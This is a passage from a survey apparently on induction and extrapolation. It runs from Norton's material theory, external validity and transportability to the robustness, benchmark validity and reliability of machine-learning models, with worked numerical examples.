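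The word "generally" is needed because some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. A chemist who infers the melting point of all bismuth risks being wrong if bismuth is like sulphur in this respect, and she can reduce this risk by learning more about bismuth.

Norton, whose slogan is "All induction is local", argues that any proposed general principle of induction is either too vague to use or not general. John Stuart Mill proposed that the course of nature is uniform, but nature is uniform only in some respects. Unless a principle specifies those respects, it doesn't justify any particular inference. But specifying them makes it a claim about particular facts, which fails wherever those facts don't hold. For example, Bertrand Russell's postulates ruled out action at a distance, so on his account induction would be impossible in any universe where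 distant bodies act on one another directly.

Norton applies the same argument to the idea that evidence supports any theory that entails it. Suppose someone measures the angles of a triangle and finds that they add up to 180°. This measurement supports Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, provided that space has the same curvature everywhere. It does not support Freud's psychology, even though Euclid's geometry and Freud's psychology together also entail it. The difference comes from a fact about space that no rule about entailment includes.

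Critics object that material postulates lead to a regress. Norton agrees in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* (2014) that anyone who relies on a postulate needs to be sure of it, and that scientists learn such facts through further inductions, which need postulates of their own. Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and others think this chain must lead back to a stage when people knew too little to justify any broad induction.

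Norton replies that the critics imagine knowledge in layers, each supported only by the layers below. In a mature science, he says, support runs in many directions, as in an arch whose stones hold one another up. Someone who doubts evolution will therefore eventually have to doubt geology, the dating of rocks and much of cosmology. Scientists can also adopt a postulate provisionally and find the evidence for it later.

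Norton's material theory explains well why chemists can trust the melting point of bismuth, but it helps less in a new field, which does not yet have a body of findings that support one another. Skeels's *A Tale of Two Nortons* describes the theory as ending the regress of justification with facts, which do not need justification as beliefs do. But a person cannot deliberately rely on a fact unless she has some reason to believe it. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, agrees with Thomas Kelly that critics should look for inductions that seem rational even when the person making them has no local background knowledge. If there are any, Norton is wrong that all induction needs such knowledge.

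### External validity and the extrapolator's circle

Social scientists came to the problem through the design of experiments. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, traces the term "external validity" to the psychologist Donald Campbell. In 1957 Campbell separated the question of whether a treatment made a difference in a specific experiment (internal validity) from the question of which populations, settings and variables the effect generalises to (external validity). Campbell and Julian Stanley kept the distinction in 1963, but separated treatment variables from measurement variables. The effect of a reading course may therefore fail to generalise because the pupils, the school, the version of the course or the reading test is different. Later definitions refer explicitly to causes. Francesco Guala, for example, calls a result externally valid if A causes B in the other circumstances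 of interest as well as in the experiment.

The simplest policy is to assume that a finding holds elsewhere unless there is a reason to doubt it. Reiss grants that this works for parachutes, because their effect is so large that differences between people hardly matter. It works badly for poisons, because species differ greatly in what is toxic to them. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott points out that the policy also makes extrapolation easier to justify when someone knows less about the two populations, because she will have fewer reasons for doubt.

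She could instead check that the populations are alike, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

1. An experiment on one population justifies a causal claim about a target only if there is reason to believe that the two are alike in the relevant respects.
2. The relevant respects are the steps through which the cause produces its effect.
3. To have reason to believe that the populations are alike in these respects, a scientist must know all of these steps in the target.
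4. A scientist who knows all of these steps in the target already knows whether the cause has its effect there.
5. Extrapolation is therefore unjustified if she lacks this knowledge and unnecessary if she has it.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in rats by blocking a hormone. To show that humans are like rats in this respect, one might show that the drug blocks the hormone in humans and that blocking it lowers their blood pressure. But these two findings already show that the drug works in humans, so the evidence from rats is no longer needed.

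### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and humans

Steel rejects the third premise. He argues that a scientist can establish enough similarity by comparing a few well-chosen steps, a method he calls comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. People who had consumed aflatoxins also had more liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which also causes it. A trial on humans would have been unethical, so the question was whether humans are more like rats or mice.

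Researchers compared the process in the three species where they could, as Trott reports from Steel's book:

| Step | Rats | Mice | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of metabolism | Similar to the others | Similar, but faster | Similar to the others |
| Second phase of metabolism | Does not detoxify the product effectively | Detoxifies the product very effectively | Does not detoxify the product effectively |

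In rat liver cells, the product of this metabolism binds to DNA at guanine, one of the four bases. Those cells then had unusually many mutations in which a guanine–cytosine pair became an adenine–thymine pair. Researchers found the same mutation in human cells grown in the laboratory and in activated cancer genes of rats given aflatoxin, but not in untreated rats. Steel concludes that the rat was the better model for humans.

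To see why this takes less than full knowledge of the target, write the process as a chain:

$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y.$$

Here $C$ is exposure, $Y$ is cancer, and $E$ is a bottleneck, a step through which every effect of $C$ on $Y$ passes. If changing $C$ also changes $E$ in humans, then no difference between rats and humans at $X$, $A$, $Z$ or $B$ has blocked the process, and researchers don't have to study those steps separately. The step from $E$ to $Y$ must still work in humans as it does in rats. Even then, the argument shows only that aflatoxin contributes to cancer, not how strongly. Human cells had more aflatoxin bound to their DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower bound on the effect in humans. Trott objects that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals, so species may not explain the difference.

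Reiss thinks the method demands too much knowledge. Biologists often understand a mechanism only long after they have accepted the causal claim, and mechanisms in societies are even harder to establish, as Steel concedes. Reiss has also questioned whether the aflatoxin researchers avoided the circle, given how much they already knew about humans.

### When the treatment is new to the target

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, objects more specifically that the aflatoxin case differs from predicting the effects of a new policy. People had already consumed aflatoxin and some already had cancer, and the researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxin was among the causes. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. A government considering a new policy faces predictive extrapolation, because neither the policy nor its effects have yet occurred in the target setting.

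Suppose that free insecticide-treated bed nets reduced malaria in one region. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Let $X$ be the number of nets handed out, $Z$ the number properly hung and $Y$ the number of infections, in the process $X \to Z \to Y$. In a region that has never had such nets, $X$ and $Z$ are zero for everyone, so no amount of existing data from the region can show whether people who receive nets would hang them. Handing out nets there to find out would lead back to the circle, because it would also reveal the effect on malaria directly and leave no need to extrapolate.

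Khosrowi suggests using evidence that economists tend to neglect. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. The answers may be unreliable, because people overestimate their diligence or say what will get them free nets. People also can't predict some effects by introspection, such as the effect of deworming on school results. But the answers can reveal an important difference between the regions, and they avoid the circle because interviews alone would not show how many infections the nets prevent.

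### Selection diagrams and the adjustment formula

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a mathematical theory, called transportability, of when an effect measured in one population can be calculated for another. The user draws a selection diagram, a causal graph for both populations with an extra node $S$ that points to every variable whose causes or distribution may differ between them. If there is no arrow from $S$ to a variable, the user is assuming that the variable arises in the same way in both populations.

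To put numbers on Khosrowi's example of class sizes, suppose a school district runs a randomised trial of smaller classes, and the share of pupils who pass an exam depends on the teacher as follows.

| Teacher | Large classes | Small classes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Less skilled | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

In this district 80% of teachers are skilled, so the average gain is $0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 2 = 10$ points. In a second district only 30% are skilled. Let $X$ be class size, $Y$ the exam result and $W$ the teacher's skill. If the districts differ only in how common skilled teachers are, the selection diagram is

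$$X \to Y \leftarrow W \leftarrow S.$$

Write $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the probability of result $y$ when someone sets class size to $x$, as in an experiment, and mark the second district's probabilities with a star. Since $S$ affects $Y$ only through $W$, the results for each kind of teacher carry over, and

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) \;=\; \sum_w P(y \mid do(x), w)\,P^*(w).$$

This adjustment formula gives a pass rate of 53% in the second district's large classes and 58% in its small ones, a gain of 5 points instead of 10. The calculation is importance weighting applied to a treatment effect. The only data it requires from the second district is a count of skilled teachers, so no trial is needed there.

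The diagram determines which formula is correct. Suppose that $W$ is a teaching certificate, which in the first district all the skilled teachers have and no others do. The second district has the same mix of skill but issues fewer certificates, so only 30% of its teachers have one. Skill is now an unmeasured variable $U$, and the diagram is

$$X \to Y \leftarrow U \to W \leftarrow S.$$

The gain in the second district is then 10 points, and reweighting by certificates would wrongly halve it. The trial results and the counts of certificates are the same in both cases, so choosing the right diagram requires knowing how the second district issues certificates.

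The bed nets need another formula, because $S$ points to $Z$, a step between treatment and outcome. If nothing else affects both $Z$ and $Y$, then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) \;=\; \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(x)).$$

The last factor is how often people in the new region would hang nets if they received them. Khosrowi says existing records cannot contain this quantity. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory is still useful, because it reduces the question about malaria to one about hanging nets.

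### Doubts about the inputs

Nancy Cartwright doubts that people can usually know what such calculations require. Khosrowi credits her and the economist Angus Deaton with suggesting that adjusting for differences in things like teacher skill helps only if the populations do not also differ at a deeper level. He distinguishes differences in how common a moderating factor is, how strongly it acts, and which causes are connected to which effects.

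In the school example, the gain is $\beta + \gamma W$ with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 10$, where $W$ is 1 for a skilled teacher and 0 otherwise. The adjustment changes the average of $W$ from 0.8 to 0.3 but keeps $\gamma$ at 10. If skilled teachers in the second district already cope well with large classes, $\gamma$ may be only 4 there, and the gain would be 3.2 points instead of 5. The sign can also change. Khosrowi imagines extra lessons that help pupils in one population but harm them in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need such lessons. One could measure $\gamma$ in the second district by trying small classes there with both kinds of teacher, but this would also measure the gain directly and make the adjustment unnecessary.

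Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss a case that shows how easily people miss a difference of this sort. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers about nutrition and provided extra food, and children's nutrition improved. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. One reason was that in many Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled the food, so mothers did not decide what the children ate. A selection diagram can represent this difference only if the person drawing it knows to ask who buys the food.

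An intervention may also change the target while it operates, so that a diagram that was correct beforehand becomes wrong. Trott recounts Steel's example of a Malaysian village where an irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. Almost everyone gained at first, but two crops required quick harvesting, so landowners began renting machines instead of hiring labourers. Poorer villagers lost wages, and the wealthy stopped providing the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure labour.

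None of this refutes Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems, which state what follows if a diagram is correct. Cartwright doubts whether anyone has good grounds for leaving an arrow out of the diagram. Leaving one out without such grounds would be what Khosrowi, following Cartwright and Steel, calls extrapolation based on hope.

### Starting from the target

Reiss thinks philosophers should stop framing the problem as one of external validity. The term suggests that a scientist should first establish a claim in an experiment and then look for a way to transfer it. He attributes the term's appeal to the belief that randomised experiments are reliable on their own. In practice, groups can differ by chance, patients can guess which treatment they are receiving, and some drop out. A scientist therefore already needs a lot of background knowledge about the case to trust an experiment's result.

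Reiss also argues numerically that one should extrapolate only if $qr > p$. Here $p$ is the probability that a hypothesis about the target is true after the best available direct study, $q$ is the probability that the corresponding hypothesis about the experimental population is true after an experiment, and $r$ is the reliability of the inference from that population to the target. If $p = 0.70$ and $r = 0.85$, then $q$ has to exceed about 0.82.

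This comparison slightly underrates extrapolation, because the hypothesis about the target may be true even if the one about the experimental population is false. Suppose the probability that it is true in that case is 0.2. With $q = 0.80$, its overall probability is then $0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.2 = 0.72$, which is more than 0.70 although $qr$ is only 0.68. A scientist can also combine both kinds of evidence.

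Reiss proposes that an inquiry begin with a hypothesis about the target, such as "vinyl chloride causes liver cancer in humans", and ask what one would expect to observe if it were true. The inquiry should then look for observations that rule out the other explanations. Confidence in the hypothesis grows as the inquiry rules out more of the serious alternatives.

Animal experiments are useful in this scheme even if animals are poor models of humans. According to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, every known human carcinogen that has been adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. A positive animal result is therefore to be expected if a substance causes cancer in humans, but it does not rule out other explanations. Vinyl chloride, for example, caused angiosarcoma of the liver in mice and rats, and doctors later found the same cancer in people exposed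 to it. Because angiosarcoma is extremely rare, a link between exposure and the disease is hard to explain unless vinyl chloride causes it. Researchers learned from the animal experiments what to look for, but their justification for concluding that vinyl chloride causes cancer in humans came from the human cases.

Reiss's proposal suits this example because people had already been exposed. For a policy nobody has tried in the target, the observations that would rule out the alternatives do not exist yet, so Khosrowi's objection to process tracing applies to Reiss's proposal as well. The agency's generalisation about carcinogens is also an induction from known carcinogens to new ones, and Norton would ask which fact justifies it. Reiss allows that animal evidence can sometimes help to justify a claim about humans, but he thinks this would take stronger general facts connecting the species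 than scientists usually have.

### Projection in machine learning

Corfield connects this literature to learned models by treating dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, as part of the general problem of induction. If the place and time of observation counted as inputs, every learning problem would involve covariate shift, because test cases always come from another place or a later time. Developers normally leave place and time out, just as they would leave out the number of whorls in a fingerprint when predicting running speed. In doing so, they assume that the relation they learn does not depend on place or time.

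Mathematicians call dropping some of the variables in this way a projection, and Corfield thinks the shared word is no coincidence. Suppose that the top-left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images of handwritten digits and 20% of the test images, and that it made no difference to the digit in training. Most people would ignore it. They would be much less confident about ignoring it if they saw the same numbers under meaningless names, so the difference must come from what they know about handwriting and pixels. Corfield's pixel also varies in training, so the data provide some evidence that it is irrelevant. The red pixel in the earlier example never varies, so background knowledge is the only reason to ignore it.

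He describes formally what a good projection would need. It is a function $f$ from inputs to a simpler description, and $f(X)$ should have nearly the same distribution in training and test. Domain-adversarial training imposes the same requirement. A function that gives every input the same description meets it perfectly but is useless, so training inputs with the same description should also have nearly the same label probabilities. The choice of $f$ also needs some restriction to prevent overfitting. As with domain-adversarial training, a function can meet all of these conditions and still confuse cats with dogs in the test images, because the label requirement covers only training inputs.

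Corfield lists several kinds of background knowledge that people have built into learning algorithms:

- Inputs with the same label tend to lie close together, so unlabelled examples can help to locate the boundary between classes.
- A digit remains the same digit after a slight shift, a slight rotation or a change in the thickness of its lines.
- A sensible set of written symbols will survive the loss of a few pixels, whereas "nineteen" over the telephone easily turns into "ninety".
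- A word between "a" and "required by" is probably a noun in a medical journal as well as in a financial newspaper.

Each assumption is the kind of local fact Norton calls a material postulate, and each can fail. For example, a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Corfield hopes that general-purpose algorithms will eventually learn the relevant invariances, because coding them by hand for every new problem takes too much effort. If Norton is right, such algorithms will still need local facts to justify what they learn. A program that learned from financial text to recognise nouns by the words around them would also work on medical journals because both use English grammar, but the financial text alone does not show that medical journals use the same grammar.

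## Philosophical accounts of when a learned model can be relied on

A school district that adopts smaller classes because they worked elsewhere is extrapolating a causal effect, whereas a hospital that adopts another hospital's diagnostic model is extrapolating a success rate, such as correct diagnoses for 90% of patients. The model gives the same answer to the same X-ray in both hospitals, but the X-rays it receives can differ, and so can which answers are correct.

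This is the easier problem in one respect, because the new hospital can test the model without an experiment, by running it on past X-rays whose diagnoses it already knows. A region that has never had free bed nets has no records of their effect. The extrapolator's circle still applies, since a hospital that has checked enough of its own cases no longer needs the first hospital's figure. The problem is also harder in that biologists can trace how a poison works in two species, whereas a model's success may depend on anything that happened to accompany the diagnosis. Its success rate can also fall because difficult cases become more common, even if every causal relation stays the same.

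Whether the model would help patients is again a causal question. Grote and colleagues cite Genin and Grote (2021), who argue that answering it would ideally take randomised trials, because the aim is for clinicians to make more reliable decisions. A model could be equally accurate in two hospitals but help patients only in the one where doctors act on its output.

### Patterns, learned models and learning algorithms

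*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of claim that someone may want to extend to new settings.

| Claim about | Example | Question for a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in the world | In the 2020 US election cycle, the median active sender of campaign emails used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of them | Is it as common in other election cycles? |
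| A learned model | A model forecast a city's weekly influenza cases to within 7 cases in 83% of its estimates | Does it do as well in other years? |
| A learning algorithm | In past data, assigning refugees to towns by algorithm raised their employment by roughly 40–70% | Does the approach work as well in other periods? |

A claim about a learning algorithm can still hold when a model it produced fails. For example, a model trained to forecast flu from searches in one city may fail in another where people search for symptoms differently, while the same algorithm works once it is retrained on local records.

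The success rate also has to be measured correctly. One input to Epic's sepsis model was whether doctors had prescribed antibiotics, which they usually do after diagnosing sepsis. Kapoor and colleagues give this as a case of leakage, in which a model receives information that it would not have when someone needs the prediction. Leakage inflates the developer's success rate even if the new hospital's patients are exactly like the old ones.

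### Robustness as a relation

People call a coffee machine robust if it generally works. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that for learned models the word means little until someone specifies four things:

- the target, which is what should stay stable,
- the modifier, which is what may change,
- the domain, which is the set of changes that count, and
- the tolerance, which is how far the target may move.

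Write $T$ for the target, $M$ for the modifier, $D$ for the domain, $\alpha$ for the tolerance and $d$ for a measure of distance. Then $T$ is robust to $M$ if

$$d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \;\le\; \alpha \quad\text{for every } m \text{ in } D,$$

where $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$. Nobody has to make the change, as long as the target would stay within the tolerance if they did.

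Freiesleben and Grote's main example is a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The target is the model's accuracy in use, and the modifier is the distribution of X-rays it receives. Suppose the model is 90% accurate with the machines that produced its training images, and 89%, 88% and 83% accurate with three other machines. If the tolerance is a drop of three points, its accuracy is robust to a switch to either of the first two of these but not across all three. If the tolerance is ten points, it is robust across all three. They think the tolerance should be much lower for clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

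The domain may have to include changes that the model itself causes. In a variant of the example, a hospital uses the model to decide which patients to treat first, and people who distrust algorithms go elsewhere. Using the model has then changed which patients it is applied to, an effect researchers call performativity.

Robustness concerns the worst case in the domain. If accuracy falls by one point at 99 hospitals and by 40 points at the hundredth, the average fall is only 1.4 points, but the model is not robust at a tolerance of three points. Freiesleben and Grote contrast robustness with uncertainty estimates, which weight each scenario by its probability and so can look reassuring when a disastrous scenario is unlikely.

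The definition has two limitations. First, a classifier that guesses at random between two diagnoses has perfectly robust accuracy, because it is right half the time everywhere. Freiesleben and Grote deal with this by requiring good performance on the training distribution before asking whether a model is robust. Second, and more seriously, the definition specifies what would have to be true for a machine that nobody has tested, but not how to find out whether it is true. The user also has to choose the domain, and no useful domain can include every possible change, since some distribution always makes the model fail. A hospital that reads that a model is "robust" therefore needs to know whether the domain included its own conditions, and what evidence there is about them.

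Freiesleben and Grote distinguish robustness from extrapolation, which they define as prediction outside the region that the training data span, with the relation between inputs and labels unchanged. Robustness also covers cases where that relation changes. When the early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value, a model diagnosing a patient with a dry cough was not extrapolating, because the training data included similar patients, but the hospital still wanted the model to stay accurate. They conclude that extrapolation is at most a special case of robustness.

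A model's average accuracy can be robust even when the model fails to extrapolate. Suppose that 0.5% of a new hospital's X-rays are of a kind absent from the training data, and the model gets all of them wrong. Its accuracy falls by less than half a point, well within a three-point tolerance. To detect the failure, someone would have to include that kind of X-ray in the domain as a separate setting.

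### Reliable processes and the right features

According to reliabilism, a theory in epistemology, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The theory suits neural networks because a process can be reliable even if nobody understands it. Grote and colleagues describe a version called computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. Computational reliabilism relies on four safeguards: formal checks and good benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the judgement of experts.

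Grote and colleagues object that the last two safeguards depend on a field having settled standards for using such models, but machine learning often unsettles a field's standards when it arrives. People disagree, for example, about how much weight a judge should give to an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose what it is meant to provide. Radiologists, for instance, could properly vouch for a COVID-19 model only if they already had good grounds for deciding when to accept its reading over their own.

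This objection is convincing for new uses but weaker where people soon learn whether a prediction was right. Weather forecasters can compare each forecast with the next day's weather, so they need not already trust a model to judge it. Even there, a model's history covers only particular conditions, and one with thousands of good forecasts of ordinary weather has no history with record storms.

Buijsman (2023) and Vandenburgh (2023), whose accounts Grote and colleagues also summarise, say more about which conditions matter. For Buijsman, a process is reliable enough if it gives correct outputs in a local range of circumstances similar to the actual ones. The range has to be large enough that the output is not right by accident. Vandenburgh argues that even guaranteed accuracy is not enough for knowledge, because the model must also register the right features and predict correctly in counterfactual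 scenarios.

The two accounts can differ on the red-pixel photographs. Rule A, which depends only on the animal, and rule B, which also depends on the corner pixel, both correctly label a photograph of a cat with a red corner. Suppose the photograph has 1,024 pixels and the similar cases are those in which one pixel turns yellow. Rule B is then wrong in only one of the 1,024 similar cases, so it seems to pass Buijsman's test. It would fail under a measure of similarity that gave the corner pixel more weight. Rule B fails Vandenburgh's test more directly, because it uses a feature that has nothing to do with cats and would have given the wrong answer if the corner pixel had been yellow.

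Vandenburgh's condition thus distinguishes two rules with identical records, but it needs a limit on which scenarios count, since Rule A would also fail if the photograph were too dark to show the animal. Choosing the scenarios is much the same task as choosing Freiesleben and Grote's domain, and Buijsman's measure of similarity has to serve a similar purpose.

A model could meet either condition without anyone knowing it. This is acceptable in a theory of knowledge, but a hospital has to decide whether to rely on the model before seeing how the model performs there, usually on the basis of a score.

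### What a benchmark score supports

Psychologists have long distinguished a person's score on an intelligence test from the conclusions that someone draws from it. They call the study of what would justify such conclusions validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to benchmarks in machine learning. If $M$ is the measured score and $I$ is the intended conclusion, someone has to supply assumptions $A$ such that

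$$M \wedge A \;\rightarrow\; I.$$

They recommend stating the conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, collecting evidence for and against each one, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They also analyse five steps common in such arguments.

| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model has the same expected error on the benchmark's distribution | Test cases are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough |
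| Extrapolation | It has the same error on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and distributions, and scores are informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | It has the same error on the task itself, such as image classification | The problem, the data and the metric represent the task |
| Predictability | No model could do better than the best one tested | The models are diverse, the data are plentiful, and someone measured the relevant features |
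| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups and has no harmful wider effects |

"Extrapolation" here means carrying an error rate to another benchmark, even if every input lies within the support of the training distribution.

For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find the generalisation step well supported, except for the concern that researchers have reused the same test images for years. The extrapolation step fails for absolute scores, because accuracy drops sharply on closely related data, but it succeeds much better for rankings. Sixteen ImageNet models ranked in nearly the same order on other image tasks, and six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers used them to train new models on a different dataset, ImageNot. Because the models were new,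 the ImageNot result concerns learning algorithms in the sense of the *REFORMS* checklist.

Rankings help someone choose between two models, but a ranking alone isn't enough to tell whether the better one will be wrong about one patient in ten or one in four. They can also reverse in a new setting, as they did for the microscope images of lymph nodes.

The conceptualisation step depends partly on how guesses are scored. About 20% of ImageNet's pictures have several plausible labels, but the benchmark accepts only one. To compensate, the ImageNet Challenge counted a prediction as correct if that label was among the model's five guesses. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct. Guesses of two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would count as wrong, even if all five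 were reasonable for a picture of a dog in a street.

The predictability step matters when every model does badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people, but not that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data had 12,942 features, about three for every family, and left out some relevant factors. For example, interviews later revealed that one child with better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family.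 Another study reached 0.53 on the same scale for the hourly wages of people in their forties.

### Inductive risk

How much evidence is enough depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. Philosophers call this idea inductive risk, for which Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Rudner (1953) and Douglas (2000). Officials who wrongly conclude that life outcomes are barely predictable may give up useful policies, while those who wrongly conclude that outcomes are highly predictable may spend public money badly and harm the people they meant to help. Statistical results can't determine how to weigh these errors against each other.

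The same model at the same hospital may therefore be reliable enough for one use but not for another. Suppose the evidence makes it 95% probable that a diagnostic model works adequately there. The hospital could use it to decide which X-rays doctors read first. If this gains one unit when the model works and loses two when it does not, the expected result is $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 2 = +0.85$. The hospital could instead discharge patients based on the model's output alone. If this gains three units when the model works and loses 100 when it does not, the expected result is $0.95 \times 3 - 0.05 \times 100 = -2.15$. To justify the second use, the probability would have to exceed about 97%.

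Freiesleben and Zezulka separate such decisions from interpreting a score. The hospital could be right to reject the second use and still accept that the model is probably adequate.

### What a held-out test cannot check

All of these steps begin with a score on held-out cases. *No free delivery service* (Nickel, 2024) argues from five premises that even this first step lacks a justification for much of modern AI.

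1. A held-out score measures the error on the held-out cases. The error on the cases of interest is something people infer from it.
2. The inference needs assumptions about how someone collected the cases or about the world.
3. The same held-out test cannot justify those assumptions without circular reasoning. If a dataset contains no night photographs, a random split leaves them out of both halves, and no score reveals that they are missing.
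4. Developers who draw test cases from the distribution of interest themselves avoid the problem. They know how they drew the cases, so they need no further assumption about the world.
5. Most large datasets instead record what people happened to click on, rate or publish. Nickel calls this passive data collection.

The theorem concerns how much can go wrong under passive collection, even with a helpful assumption. Let $f$ be a table of every user's opinion of every film, and assume that it has rank at most $k$, which means that $k$ numbers for each film and $k$ for each user determine every rating. With $k = 2$, for example, a film's numbers might be its amounts of comedy and suspense, and a user's numbers her taste for each. Suppose a user has rated only one film, which has one unit of each, and gave it 5. Her two tastes must add up to 5, but one rating cannot determine them separately,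 so her rating of a pure comedy could still be 0, 5 or anything else.

Nickel calls a setting test-valid if, for at least one model $h$, some estimate $\theta$ of its error satisfies

$$\Pr_f\big[\,|\theta - L_f(h)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

Here $L_f(h)$ is the model's average error over all pairs of users and films if $f$ is the true table, and $f$ is drawn at random from the tables that fit both the data and the assumption. The condition for validity uses the $k$-core, the largest group of users and films in which each member has at least $k$ ratings linking it to others in the group. If any user or film is outside the $k$-core, the probability above is zero for every $\varepsilon$, every model and every estimate, including estimates that reweight the data.

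Passive data usually leave many users and films outside. The number of ratings per user tends to follow a power law, with a few very active users and many who rate little. If there are $n$ users, the expected number for whom validation can be valid is at most

$$n\,u(k)\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly heavy users become rare and $u$ varies slowly. With values that match a well-known dataset of book ratings, the share of users is $(8/k)^{2.38}$. It is 100% for $k=8$, 59% for $k=10$, 11% for $k=20$ and 0.2% for $k=100$. Collecting more data in the same way helps very slowly, because most new ratings go to items that already have many.

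To illustrate the problem, Nickel fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens 100k, a standard set of film ratings. All of them matched the known ratings almost exactly, but the median difference between two tables on the unknown ratings was 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair. The problem also affects some groups more than others. At rank 60, validation could be valid for 67% of the technicians in the data but only 14% of the homemakers.

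The premises are hard to dispute, but the theorem's strength depends on its other assumptions. The main version allows ratings of any size and treats all the remaining tables as equally likely. No probability distribution is uniform over an unlimited range, so the zero must be a limit as the range widens. Nickel treats bounded ratings in a supplement. The MovieLens result is less surprising given that a table of rank 50 for 943 users and 1,682 films has about 129,000 free parameters, more than the 100,000 ratings. Someone with reason to believe that a few numbers describe people's tastes would get a much better result, but that reason could not come from the held-out score.

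Whether the problem arises also depends on the choice of target. Nickel's target is all pairs of users and films or, in a parallel argument about question answering, all possible statements of fact. A film service does not face the problem if it only wants to know how well it predicts the ratings people already tend to give. It does when it starts recommending films that its users would never have found themselves, which is a new setting in this report's sense even though the users and films are the same.

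### Predictive success and background theory

Nickel proposes collecting better data, in particular ratings that enlarge the $k$-core. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that data can never be enough, because, as in Goodman's riddle, models that fit the same data can make opposite predictions. For example, someone who wants a neural network to classify tomorrow's patient as healthy can add that answer to the training data, and a large enough network will have some parameter setting that fits both the original data and the added answer.

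A long run of successful predictions does not guarantee that a model will remain reliable, because future cases may come from another distribution. Nobody can list in advance every circumstance in which a model will fail, so it is not enough to reply that the model was never meant for those cases. Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before they found that the laws do not always hold.

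The problem affects all of science, but Scorzato argues that established scientific models have an advantage because they cover a wide range of phenomena with relatively few assumptions and parameters. Many of those parameters must also agree with experiments in quite different fields. A deep network needs little background science to build, but it may have billions of parameters, which developers usually readjust for each new application without requiring them to stay near their old values.

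The difference matters most in a new setting. Scientists normally state where a model applies in terms of things they can measure, so an engineer can see that a pressure is outside a formula's range and decline to use the formula. Nobody knows exactly which features a deep network has learned to use, so nobody can give the new hospital a complete list of what to check. The numerical weather model's advantage on record-breaking events is consistent with this difference.

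Scorzato thinks simplicity helps people to see what they are assuming, and to identify the serious rival models whose disagreement shows how uncertain a prediction is. He does not claim that simplicity makes a model true, or conclude that people should reject deep networks, since there is often no simpler model for the same task. One objection is that simplicity depends on vocabulary, as the case of "grue" and "bleen" showed. Scorzato replies that the assumptions must include quantities that people can measure, which limits how short any theory can be. But this may not exclude "grue", since a colour sensor with a clock could measure it.

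Scorzato's argument matters less where people can check each output. A network that suggests new drugs may be wrong most of the time and still be useful, because a laboratory tests its suggestions. But such checks are often impractical in safety-critical systems that act in real time, and testing the suggested drugs does not show how many good candidates the network missed.

### Learned models as idealised models

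In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan is more optimistic about models that do not resemble what they describe. She compares them to toy models such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move around a board according to how many of their neighbours are like them. No city works like this, since the model makes moving free and leaves out institutional racism. It still supports the true claim that even weak preferences about neighbours can make a city prone to segregation.

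Sullivan argues that a learned model can be informative even if it is idealised, as long as someone knows how to translate facts about the model into claims about the world. A well-known network for detecting skin cancer works on images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, which look less like a mole than the originals do. A colour-inverted photograph also looks less like its subject than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from it. Finding out whether a model's idealisations fail takes evidence from outside the model. Without such evidence, the skin-cancer network shows at most that certain features may be signs of melanoma.

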